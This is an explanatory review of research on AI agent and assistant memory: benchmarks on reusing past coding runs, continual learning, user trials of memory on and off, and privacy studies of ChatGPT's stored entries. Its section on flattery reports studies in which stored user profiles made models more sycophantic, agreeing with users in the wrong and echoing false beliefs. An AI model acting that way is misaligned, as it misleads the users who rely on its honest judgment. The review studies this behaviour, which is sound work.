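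How much a retry in the same session can help depends on the type of system. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), systems that fetched documents lost accuracy mainly in their worst runs, and their best runs were largely unaffected. Models that answered without documents lost accuracy across all their runs. Another attempt in the old session may therefore be enough for a system that fetches documents, but it makes more sense to go straight to a new session with a consolidated brief when the model answers without them.

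## What agents gain from remembering earlier tasks

A developer who discards an agent's context may also give up the chance for it to get better with practice over many tasks. A person who has repaired three hundred bugs usually repairs the next one faster, even in unfamiliar code, because they have learned which mistakes are common and when not to trust a passing test. Knowledge of a particular project, such as where the payment code is or which backend the team approved, is different, and a short instruction file can hold much of it. If agents also gained a lot from practice, the loss from discarding context would grow with every month of work.

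Few experiments separate the two, because researchers usually give an agent memories from the project it is already working on.

### Three hundred past runs

In *SWE Context Bench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents can reuse past work. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,100 public bug-fixing tasks and kept the record of every run, including the poor ones. They then used links between issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub to find 376 new tasks, each related to earlier work. A smaller version, SWE-ContextBench Lite, has 300 past runs and 99 new tasks.

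The related tasks can be very close. In at least 113 of the 376 cases, a single pull request fixed both issues, so a good record of one task could contain much of the answer to the other. Even so, the agent's results depended on which record it got and in what form. On the 99 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 solved:

- 26.3% with no record of earlier runs
- 22.2% when it could choose from summaries of all 300 runs
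- 27.3% with the full transcript of the right run
- 34.3% with a summary of the right run

When the agent chose a summary itself, it found the right one for only 36% of tasks. Across all 376 tasks, the right summary helped all five agents tested, with gains of 1.1 to 5.3 points, including 3.7 for Sonnet.

Chen and colleagues tested REM with the same 99 tasks, past runs and model, but in a different harness. The agent solved 23 tasks both with the right summary and without it, so the eight-point gain disappeared. Each of these figures comes from one run, and three runs with no memory solved 23, 26 and 25 tasks. Chance could explain part of the disagreement, and the harness may explain the rest. The agent did no better with the full transcript of the right run, solving 24 tasks, and the weighted token count rose by 70%. The agent took 50 turns instead of 70, so it explored less on its own.

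REM handles past runs in three steps:

1. Before the new tasks begin, a model turns each transcript of 55K to 170K tokens into a document of about 270 tokens. The document covers where the fault was, what caused it, how the agent fixed it and how it checked the fix.
2. At the start of a new task, the software finds the document that best matches the problem and gives it to the agent.
3. If one of the agent's tests fails, the software also shows it the edits from that past run, then removes them after one turn.

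The table shows the results for Sonnet 4.5, using the price weights from the earlier cost formula. The summary and transcript rows come from one run of the 99 tasks, and the other rows average three runs.

| What the agent received | Tasks solved | Weighted tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.9% | 452K |
| Summary of the right run | 23.2% | 378K |
| Transcript of the right run | 24.2% | 768K |
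| REM's document only | 26.9% | 374K |
| Document, with past edits from the agent's first edit | 25.3% | 423K |
| Document, with past edits kept after a failed test | 24.9% | 353K |
| Document, with past edits for one turn after a failed test | 27.6% | 374K |

REM did better than no memory in each of the three runs, but by the earlier calculation the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.22). The full system succeeded on 82 of 297 attempts and the document alone on 80, so the data can't show that the timed recall in the third step adds anything. Leaving old edits in the context seemed to cancel the gain.

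The 17% saving in tokens is more solid, since it appeared in all three runs. The average time per task also fell, from 11.9 to 8.8 minutes. The token figure seems to cover only the agent's own work, and not the tokens used to write the 300 documents. Over a single pass through the 99 tasks, writing them would add roughly 25K weighted tokens per task, leaving about two-thirds of the saving. More would remain if the developer kept reusing the documents.

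Chen and colleagues think the form of the memory matters more than its relevance. They found that the agent went on to use 27% of the file and function names in the transcript of the right run, 46% of those in the summary and 69% of those in REM's document.

These results don't show that agents learn from practice. Every labelled past run came from the same project as its new task, and the documents list files and functions, so they mostly supply project knowledge. Chen and colleagues gave the agent an unrelated summary as a control, but not an unrelated document in REM's format, so it is unclear whether the gain came from the document's information about the project or from a format that prompts the agent to work in an orderly way.

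### Stronger models gained less

Chen and colleagues also ran four other Claude models once each on the 99 tasks. The table compares these runs with the first Sonnet 4.5 run. The last column gives the change in weighted tokens when the agent received only the document that REM retrieved.

| Model | No memory | Right document | Retrieved document | Full REM | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
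| Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 23.2% | 24.2% | 21.2% | −14% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 23.2% | 26.3% | 27.3% | 27.3% | −17% |
| Opus 4.6 | 31.3% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 31.3% | −18% |
| Opus 4.8 | 47.5% | 42.4% | 39.4% | 40.4% | +8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 47.5% | −1% |

The three weaker models solved more tasks with the document and used fewer tokens. The two strongest solved fewer tasks with every form of memory, by 2 to 9 points, and saved almost no tokens. Opus 4.8 lost 5 points even when the researchers gave it the document from the right run, so poor retrieval can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model able to find the fault unaided follows the old run's account instead of reasoning for itself, but they didn't test this directly.

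With one run per model, even the largest drop is only borderline evidence of harm. Opus 4.8 solved 39 of 99 tasks with the retrieved document and 47 without it. By McNemar's test, that difference is significant at the 5% level only if no more than 12 tasks changed outcome between the two runs, and the paper doesn't report that number. The losses under different forms of memory aren't independent evidence either, because Chen and colleagues compared them all with the same no-memory run. If that run scored unusually high by chance, every form of memory would look harmful.

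Newer models may also gain less from notes because they may have seen the fixes in training, since the tasks are public GitHub issues. If so, notes about those bugs would be useless to them, but notes about a company's private code could still help.

Other results suggest that strong models lose little by forgetting earlier tasks, but don't show that memory harms them. In the CoReMem experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 solved the same number of tasks with a note from the last session as without one. REM gives developers reason to run a short trial without memory for each model they use.

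### Lessons from other kinds of work

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, came closer to isolating the effect of experience. They tested agents on six coding benchmarks, ranging from short programming puzzles to repairs in large projects and machine-learning research. On each benchmark, the agent could draw only on memories from the other five, so it had no earlier runs of the same kind of task to copy from.

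The memories took four forms, ranging from concrete lists of commands and their output to abstract insights that left out file names and other specifics. The insights worked best. GPT-5 mini scored 52.3% with no memory, 53.4% with raw commands and 56.0% with insights. Insights also raised DeepSeek V3.2's score by 2.6 points and Qwen3-Coder's by 1.8.

These gains are small, and the researchers measured them with Pass@3, which normally counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The largest gain on any benchmark, 8.3 points, appears to be one extra task out of twelve. But all three models improved on average, and the improvement can't have come from knowing the test project. Kim and colleagues attribute most of it to working habits, such as inspecting the interfaces before editing, checking the result strictly and avoiding commands that fail in the test environment.

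A developer could add habits like these to the instruction file, so agents wouldn't need memory to acquire them. If such habits are most of what agents learn from practice, developers can discard context and keep most of the benefit. The study included no model as strong as Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, and a strong model may already have these habits from training.

### Tasks that build on one another

Memory should help most when a job contains facts that an agent can discover only by doing it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes six such jobs. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have obscure names and store prices inconsistently. It can run up to 15 queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename some tables, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

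They ran each system with its history and with a fresh start for every question, then computed

gain = (score with history − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a fresh agent scores 40 out of 100, a gain of 25% means that its history recovers a quarter of the missing 60 points, raising the score to 55. All 12 combinations of model and memory method gained between 6.2% and 25.4%, with the highest gain from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context. Notes usually worked less well than the full history. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% from the full history and 7.8% from its own notepad, although the memory system Mem0 did as well as the full history.

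Asawa and colleagues included only jobs where they expected memory to help, so these figures come from work full of hidden, reusable facts and probably overstate how much forgetting hurts performance in an average job. Even on these jobs, the best system gained little on the codebase task, a poker game and a set of medical studies. Agents also held on to early mistakes after feedback had shown them to be wrong. Among the systems that kept the full history, the larger model gained less in both families that allow a comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% and Sonnet 25.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2% and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash 16.4%.

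*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on series of three to five related machine-learning tasks, such as forecasting demand in different electricity systems. Agents had 30 minutes for each task by default. One copy of the agent kept its conversation and files from task to task, and the other started each task fresh.

They measured the quality of the final solution and how early good solutions appeared. For the second measure, they averaged the quality of the best solution so far over the whole 30 minutes. An agent that reaches a score of 80 after 6 minutes gets 64 on this measure, and one that reaches 80 after 15 minutes gets 40, though both end with the same score. The table shows how many points the persistent copy gained on a 100-point scale.

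| Agent | Final score, fresh start | Gain in final score | Gain in speed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner when they could remember earlier tasks, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up clearly better. The two strongest agents ended up worse, but by about as much as Qin and colleagues saw results vary between repeats of the same experiment, so the losses are best read as no change. Most of the benefit was a head start. Kimi K3, for example, reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner with memory than without. No agent kept an advantage once the researchers adjusted for the time and quality of the first solution, so remembering did not make the agents better at improving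 a solution they already had.

Their other experiment resembles a reset with a handoff note. The agent began each task in one series with a fresh session and either notes on the earlier tasks, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. Relevant notes gave three of the four agents a better first solution than unrelated ones did, but slowed the same three down afterwards. The relevance of the notes made little difference to the final results, except for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse with the relevant ones. In one case, a very specific note led Sonnet to stay with a weaker type of forecasting model.

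Agents often don't reuse what they have saved. Wu, Passenger and Song (2026), in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, followed an agent through a series of games that come without instructions. The agent wrote scripts to help itself, but only 33 of 630 references to those scripts came from a later task than the one they were written for. Most scripts contained details of the level the agent was on and stopped working when it changed, so the agent would have lost very little if the scripts had been deleted. The agent also added to its notes without ever correcting them, so they came to contradict each other.

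*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has the most realistic material, with 120 jobs in fields such as finance, law and chip design. Each job has five assignments that build on one another. In one job, an engineer lists the bug fixes that an old processor design lacks, then uses the list to patch the design, approve its security and write a notice to customers. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, completing 47.7% of all assignments and all five assignments in 23.3% of jobs. These scores can't be used to estimate how much forgetting lowers performance, because an agent can fail an assignment either because it is hard or because the agent forgot something, and one failure ends the job.

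These sequences are far shorter than the months an agent might spend working for one company. Qin and colleagues' longest series took about two and a half hours at the default budget, and Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that their sequences, with tens of problems each, are shorter than the longest real deployments. Over months, an agent would accumulate much more information, both useful and misleading, and these results may not carry over to such long use.

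### The dispute over continual learning

One common argument holds that AI hasn't replaced office workers mainly because it can't keep learning on the job, and that smarter models won't replace many of them until those models can learn as employees do. A model may already outperform most people on a well-defined task, but much of a worker's value comes from what they pick up over months, such as which client prefers a phone call and what the manager always corrects. An agent with fixed weights and no memory loses this kind of knowledge at the end of each session.

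The usual view is that text is enough for an agent to learn from earlier tasks. The developer can put months of records into a long context, or the agent can keep notes and look things up. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, makes the general case that agents can adapt this way with no change to their weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls it plausible that readable, text-based learning could automate most white-collar jobs, and cites a post by HunterJay that argues for this at length.

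The experiments support part of each position. Text clearly carries facts from one task to the next, and most of what the office worker in the example learns is facts. But the best system in Asawa and colleagues' tests captured only a quarter of the available improvement, and a longer history causes the long-context degradation described earlier. There is much less evidence that text makes agents better at the work itself. Kim and colleagues found gains of two to four points, and Qin and colleagues found faster starts but no better improvement afterwards. The disagreement therefore depends mainly on how much of a worker's growing value comes from facts that somebody could write down, which probably differs a great deal between a claims handler and a surgeon.

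Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher quoted in the same post, believes a harder kind of learning is "simply impossible" for language models. He means what people did between 30,000 BC and today, when they invented new fields, and then further fields that built on those, with no outside help. If he is wrong, he says, it would at least require continual updates to the weights. He argues that models struggle with large amounts of interrelated complexity when their original training contained nothing like it. A context window holding centuries of new knowledge would be the extreme case.

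One objection to Byrnes's argument is that no human scientist holds a whole field in mind either, and an agent could look things up in a library it had written. The argument still partly holds, because a scientist who uses a library has spent years learning to understand it, and that learning changed the scientist's brain. Another objection is that developers release new models often, so discoveries can enter the weights through ordinary training. That doesn't meet Byrnes's condition that the AI system work without human input, but a company that only wants useful research doesn't need to meet it.

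If Byrnes is right that notes can't produce open-ended discovery, discarding them doesn't make such discovery any less likely. The obstacle would be a separate decision not to let weights change after release. That decision also matters more for safety, since a reviewer can read and delete a note but can't easily read a change to the weights.

### What forgetting will cost as models improve

Evidence suggests that stronger models will need fewer reminders about how to work. In REM, the Continual Learning Bench and the machine-learning series, stronger models usually gained less from their history than weaker ones. These comparisons cover only a few models, often with one run each, so the trend is plausible but not established.

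Agents may instead lose more from forgetting facts that exist only in earlier conversations, like the approved backend in Muku's experiment, as companies give them longer jobs with more such facts. The loss will also grow if developers learn to build better memory. The experiments measure what agents lose today, when they often pick the wrong record, keep outdated notes and ignore their own scripts. Asawa and colleagues' best system missed three-quarters of the available improvement, which is roughly the most that better memory could still add on those jobs. A developer that discards context would give up that potential gain.

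To settle the question, researchers could run the same long series of tasks, on private projects, in four ways:

- a fresh session each time, with the project's instruction file
- the same, with a reviewed list of general lessons from other projects
- the same, with the agent's own notes on this project
- a persistent agent that keeps everything

The difference between the first two would measure the value of experience, and the difference between the second and third the value of project knowledge beyond the instruction file. The researchers should also compare the gaps at the tenth task and the hundredth. If the gaps stay level, forgetting sets the agent back by the same amount each session, like re-onboarding. If they widen, the agent is improving with practice, and a reset sets it back further the longer it has worked. Qin and colleagues found that, for four of their five agents, the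 persistent copy's lead on artificial tasks was larger on every later task than on the first. But neither copy had anything to remember on the first task, and a series of five is too short to show whether the lead keeps growing.

Such a test should include the strongest models available, because it is unclear whether memory helps or hurts them. Confirming a difference in success rate as small as REM's would take over a thousand pairs of runs, so measuring steps and time would give an answer sooner.

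Byrnes's claim that the weights have to change needs a different test. Researchers could invent a large body of connected rules that appears nowhere in a model's training, such as the laws of an imaginary chemistry, and have agents discover it piece by piece. One group would keep notes, and the other would also train on what it found. If the group with only notes kept up with the other as the rules multiplied, that would count against his claim. If it stalled at some number of rules while the other group continued, developers would know roughly how much an agent can learn from text alone.

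## How much users want an assistant that remembers them

Hidden tests can measure how much a coding agent loses in a reset. No such test exists for most conversations about a recipe, a trip or a quarrel with a friend, so how much forgetting matters there depends largely on what users want from the assistant. If many of them would switch to an assistant that remembers them, clearing stored memory between conversations would do a developer serious harm, even if its assistant's answers were just as good.

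### What would count as evidence of demand

The best evidence would come from a company switching memory off for a random group of users and counting how many still used the assistant three months later. Detecting a fall in that share from 60% to 59% would take about 38,000 people in each group, by the same statistical standard as the earlier sample sizes. Most university researchers can't recruit that many people, but it would be a small experiment for a company with millions of users. No major assistant company appears to have published one.

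None appears to have published opt-out rates either, and those would be hard to interpret because some users don't know they can opt out. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of 20 people who used ChatGPT for software work, 15 knew that information could carry over between conversations, and only 12 knew about features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. A long list of saved memories doesn't show demand either, because ChatGPT can save details without being asked, as *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) documents.

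The table ranks the kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Main weakness | Published by October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Return visits by users who randomly got memory or none | Small effects take tens of thousands of people to detect | No |
| Ratings by volunteers who randomly got memory or none | Volunteers are paid, and trials are short with set topics | Yes |
| Share of users who switch memory off | Many don't know about the setting | No |
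| Surveys | People may not do what they say | Mostly on nearby questions |
| Complaints | Nobody counts the satisfied users | Yes |
| Companies' own claims | They mostly measure recall | Yes |

### Repeating facts and being known

People can want two things from an assistant's memory. One is not having to repeat facts, such as a food allergy, their children's ages or the layout of a monthly report. The other is being known as a person, with a shared history the assistant can draw on.

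Companies now sell memory both as a way to save users from repeating themselves and as a way for an assistant to know who they are. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) traces how their wording changed. When OpenAI launched memory in February 2024, it promised to save users "from having to repeat information". By April 2025, the head of Microsoft AI was writing that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". Such wording shows what companies think users want, which is weak evidence of what users do want.

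The distinction matters for a reset policy because users can meet the first demand themselves by writing the facts down, but the second is harder to replace. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, one participant said, "If he can remember on his own, I feel more immersed." Another described a role-play character that silently put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating a gesture from an earlier scene. The user valued this because the two of them had done it before, even though it saved no typing.

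Surveys give only a rough idea of how many people might want an assistant that remembers them, since their questions cover companionship or confiding, not memory. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support, with a smaller share using them for companionship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 UK adults whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. A third had, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The British question covers more kinds of use, which probably explains much of the gap between that third and Pew's one in ten.

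In a June 2026 survey of 1,944 US adults by the search company DuckDuckGo, reported by PPC Land, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they kept from people close to them. They may want the chatbot to remember what they said, or they may have confided in it because they expected it to forget.

### Trials with memory on and off

Two large randomised trials compared assistants with and without memory, and neither found that people liked the one with memory better.

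Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 participants talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. For some participants, the model could read their earlier chats. Participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was, and access to past chats made no detectable difference to any of these ratings. The trial could detect fairly small effects. Versions of the model that the researchers made warmer and more personal scored 7.4 points higher for engagement than colder versions, give or take about two points.

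Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, ran a similar trial at Google DeepMind with 992 people, who discussed a set topic about their relationships with a chatbot each day for five days. One group's chatbot remembered nothing, another's received a summary of the earlier sessions, and a third's received a profile drawn from a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. Both personalised groups rated their chatbot as clearly more tailored to them, but not as more useful, more competent or closer to them. All three groups came to think more highly of their chatbot over the five days.

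The difference in dropouts between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. This is the closest thing to a published retention figure, but it is weak evidence because participants earned $20 an hour and a bonus for finishing.

Memory may still have changed how people behaved. Participants' rate of disclosing personal details, measured by counting messages, grew faster when the chatbot remembered them than when it didn't, though the researchers treat this result as exploratory. They also report that, in Kirk and colleagues' trial, access to past chats made people see the AI more as a friend than a tool. If these findings hold, memory can deepen a relationship without making any single conversation more satisfying.

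Participants in both trials had little reason to want an assistant with memory. The researchers chose the topics, and a participant could discuss each day's topic without mentioning the previous day's. A person planning a wedding over several months would lose far more if the assistant forgot earlier sessions.

### Comparing answers to people's own questions

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) came closer to ordinary use. Its 87 participants drew up memory profiles from their own ChatGPT accounts and supplied questions they had recently asked. For each question, a model wrote one answer with relevant memories in its context and one without, and the participants chose the one they would rather receive. The researchers also varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories.

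| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use personal context whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The first two rows are close to a tie, and the third shows a fairly clear preference for answers without memory. Preferences also depended on the model. With the middle instruction, people preferred the answers with memory from Claude Opus 5 (48% to 37%) and GPT-5.2 (44% to 35%), but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro (31% to 60%). A developer therefore can't assume that its users will react the way another company's do.

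Participants judged only the 15 questions out of 100 for which memory had changed the answer most, so the effects, good and bad, are larger than in everyday use. But the study left out questions that depended on an earlier conversation, where forgetting does the most damage. Individual choices were also unstable. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time.

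Automatic judges chose the answer with memory much more often than users did. When users had a strong preference, they chose it 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, chose it 67% of the time, and a model trained to score answers chose it 81% of the time. A company that relies on such judges to test its memory feature will probably overestimate how much users like it.

### The few conversations where memory matters

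Satisfaction ratings could miss a real demand for memory if it matters a lot in a few conversations and not at all in the rest. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) found a pattern like this. For four months, 40 people wrote to an AI diary companion, which in each session had anything from a short summary of past conversations to the full history. With more history, the model's accuracy on test questions about past conversations rose from 20% to 70%. Satisfaction stayed flat, although the full history used 22 times as many input tokens as the summary and made replies slower.

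The study suggests that a short summary captures most of what diary users value. It doesn't show that people would be equally happy with an assistant that forgot everything, because every version had at least the summary.

The researchers then searched the 1,872 sessions for moments when memory mattered, and found 62 sessions in which a user repeated something the companion should have known, or about one in every 30. This is a minimum, because the search caught only explicit remarks such as "as I mentioned before". When users referred to the past, they gave higher ratings if the reply showed that the companion remembered. The gap was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, but it comes from only 48 sessions, and other differences between those sessions might explain it.

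Those 48 sessions were about 4% of the 1,270 that the researchers analysed. Even if remembering raised satisfaction by half a standard deviation in each of them, the average over all sessions would rise by only about 0.02 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues designed their trial to detect effects of 0.3, so it would have missed a benefit of this kind.

The model did not always use the information it had. When one user planned to relax to the music the companion had recommended, it wished her a peaceful moment but named none of the artists. The same model could list them when asked directly. Newer models used the past more often in conversation, but none improved steadily with more history. This difference between remembering information and using it complicates OpenAI's claims about its memory feature. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT's success rate at recalling facts rose from 41.5%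 in 2024 to 82.8% in 2026. That is a large technical improvement, but Sumida and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a similar rise in satisfaction.

### Stale facts and unwanted reminders

A memory that comes up at the wrong moment can be worse than none. In the diary study, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation below the user's norm in the eight sessions where the companion raised the past at a bad time. Eight sessions are too few to prove much, but people have made the same complaint elsewhere.

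The Wall Street Journal collected several such complaints in May 2026, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times as *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told his chatbot about his divorce so that it would stop including his wife in travel plans. It then blamed the divorce when he asked for help with his schedule and when he complained about work. It also brought up his diet when he wanted a restaurant on holiday. Mike Taylor, a consultant who had once mentioned that he was British, got recommendations for British pubs when he wanted American dive bars, and he has turned memory off.

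The article also warns that a chatbot can mistake a relative's condition for the user's own. In its example, someone asks about a child's ADHD symptoms and, weeks later, gets productivity advice meant for a person with attention difficulties. The article presents this as a possibility and cites no actual case.

We can't tell from these stories how common the problem is. Del Rosario still sees value in memory. He likes that the chatbot knows his children need car seats, and says that after a hard few years "it feels good to be seen". He now uses separate chatbots for separate parts of his life.

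People who use chatbots for emotional support have made similar requests. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), one participant who had vented about a bad day didn't want the chatbot to bring it up next time, and another wanted to block certain memories temporarily. When a participant in the companion interviews asked for an iced drink on a hot day, the character kept repeating an old warning about cold drinks.

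OpenAI acknowledges that facts saved by ChatGPT's earlier memory feature tended to go out of date and become inaccurate or less relevant. The new version updates its profile of the user in the background, which may help with facts that expire on a known date, such as a trip. But it can't record that a runner has torn a ligament if the runner never mentions it.

Deciding when a memory is irrelevant seems to be harder for models than storing it. In one version of the test in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people correctly ignored an irrelevant preference 86% of the time, while models did so 6% to 38% of the time, even though they were instructed to check whether each memory applied. When a user wanted a gift for a cat, one model favoured party presents because it remembered that the user liked lively reunions. In part of the test, more capable models did worse. In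 another benchmark, *OP-Bench* (2026), memory software often fetched irrelevant memories, and in *AlpsBench* (2026) models treated hypothetical details from old chats as facts about the user.

### When memory makes an assistant flatter the user

Users can notice an assistant's unwanted remark about their divorce, but they're less likely to notice that stored details have made it too quick to agree with them, a fault researchers call sycophancy.

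Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chats from 38 US college students, averaging about 90 messages each. They gave several models descriptions of personal disputes in which the person asking might be in the wrong, and a judge model checked whether each reply said the person was wrong. When a model was also given a student's memory profile, the measure of flattering agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so newer models may have less of this problem, but one result can't establish that.

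*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with giving the model the old chats, and the memory systems made models more sycophantic. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the chats, possibly because a short list of facts about someone keeps their opinions and drops the conversations in which the model disagreed. In *PersistBench* (2026), models echoed false beliefs stored in the user's profile, or deferred to expertise the profile claimed, even though the test questions were factual.

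This makes satisfaction a poor guide to whether memory serves users, because they may well rate flattering answers highly. Kirk and colleagues' warmer models scored higher for engagement and likeability but no higher for helpfulness. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has drafted a law that would require chatbots for teenagers to wipe their memory between sessions, so that the chatbots can't keep building on a user's harmful state of mind.

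### If users wrote the facts down themselves

A developer that discards context could still let users supply a written profile or a folder of files for each project, which would serve the same purpose as a coding agent's instruction file. Tools for this already exist, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists custom instructions and uploaded files, alongside past chats, among the sources that ChatGPT's memory draws on.

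Akbulut and colleagues' third group is the nearest test of whether a profile could replace memory, because its profiles came from what people had said about themselves in a questionnaire. The chatbot with a profile did as well as the one with memory on usefulness, competence and closeness, but so did the chatbot with neither. Since memory showed no benefit on these measures, the result can't show that a profile would replace it. The missing experiment would have people bring their own long-running projects to a chatbot with memory, a profile or neither.

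For project work, a folder may suit people better than memory. Participants in *Biased or Personalized?* tended to prefer memory that stayed within a project to memory about them as people. Del Rosario's separate chatbots serve the same purpose. A folder would keep information about a divorce out of the work schedule without relying on the model to filter out what is irrelevant.

Writing a profile takes effort, though. The questionnaire took participants a median of 26 minutes. If a profile saves 20 seconds of explanation per conversation, the guess used earlier for developers, it would take 78 conversations to make up for 26 minutes of writing, or 15 to make up for five minutes. Regular users would get there quickly, but many people won't write a profile, and those who do have to keep it up to date. A developer could reduce the effort by having the assistant suggest additions for the user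 to approve.

A profile might not reduce flattery. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, profiles caused the largest increases in flattery, although a model had written them. A profile the user wrote would skip the extraction step that *Recalling Too Well* found harmful, but neither study tested one.

Written text could probably meet most of the demand for not repeating oneself, though less conveniently, but the demand to be known would be much harder to meet this way. The companion user wanted the character to remember "on his own", and a character that reads out what the user typed into a form isn't doing that. Such users are a minority, but they may matter disproportionately to a developer, since heavy users of AI in Kirk and colleagues' survey were 11 times as likely as others to have turned to it for company or emotional support.

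## How far privacy concerns reduce the demand for memory

Some people want an assistant that knows them, but others are uneasy about how much it already knows. If enough of them are, a developer that discards context for safety reasons could market this as a privacy feature and win back some of the customers it would lose to assistants with memory. However, it would have to attract people who can already switch memory off in the products they use.

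Clearing an agent's context after every session is also only part of what a customer worried about privacy might ask for, because the company can still keep every transcript on its servers.

### What ChatGPT saves without a request

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* studied 80 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They used their right under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to get a copy of their ChatGPT history, and then donated it. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of use. Nearly all lived in Europe or the United States, and almost three-quarters were men. Sixty-five had entries in ChatGPT's memory, 2,050 in all.

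The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" or "forget", and found a request in only 84 cases. ChatGPT had created the other 96% unasked. This search could miss requests worded differently, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found no request behind 95% of 7,051 entries from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its search also caught misspellings and requests in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu.

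According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT could save useful details without a request but was trained not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4o label the entries. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of them, and the special categories that the law protects most strictly, such as health, religion and political opinions, in 7%. Of the participants, 54% had at least one entry in these special categories. The labels are rough, because on a sample of 100 entries two researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74%. Personal data also includes a person's name, which appeared in 41% of the entries with such data.

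The study also found psychological information in 52% of entries. This is less alarming than it sounds, because nearly three-quarters of those entries recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Emotions appeared in about 7% of all entries.

GPT-4o classified 77% of entries as stating or paraphrasing something the user had said, and another 14% as logical inferences. The remaining 9% had weak support or none. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Some entries may have looked unsupported only because they came from uploaded files, which GPT-4o did not have access to.

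Zaman and Hoque report health information in 41% of their entries. They rate 82% of all entries "no risk", the lowest score on their scale, so more than half of the entries with health information posed no privacy risk by their measure. The most common kind was a person's age, gender or occupation, given as background to a question. They argue that memory disproportionately retains high-risk details, but their figures don't show this, because 3.6% of both the memory entries and the original conversations fell into the two highest risk levels. Still, one entry in 28 in those levels is a lot for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

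Clearing the memory would remove only a small part of the personal information the company holds, because the chats contain far more of it. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, GPT-4o rewrote messages that revealed personal details, including about 12,800 of the 20,900 messages that had not led to a memory.

Both studies examined ChatGPT's older feature, which saves separate entries that users can read, so their figures may not describe the newer version well.

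### What users believe and what they object to

Many users don't know what an assistant stores. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students in their twenties. Some thought memory ended with the chat. Others thought the company trained the model on their conversations, and several, including an AI researcher, said they didn't know how it worked. A company that advertised ephemeral context would seem to offer nothing new to people who already believe memory ends with the chat.

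Participants feared leaks of unpublished research, source code and bank statements. They also worried that someone could use a profile of their habits for scams or advertising, or combine harmless details to identify them. One participant could delete a memory in the app but was "skeptical whether it will be deleted from their database". Another hoped that the model's runs would be "mutually independent", which is very close to asking for ephemeral context. A third habitually started from scratch, mainly because the assistant kept applying an old requirement to new code, which is a complaint about quality rather than privacy.

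Participants in the same interviews often praised memory, because it saved them from repeating themselves and could make the assistant feel closer. They mostly wanted finer control, such as timed deletion, separate memories for separate purposes and a private mode like a browser's.

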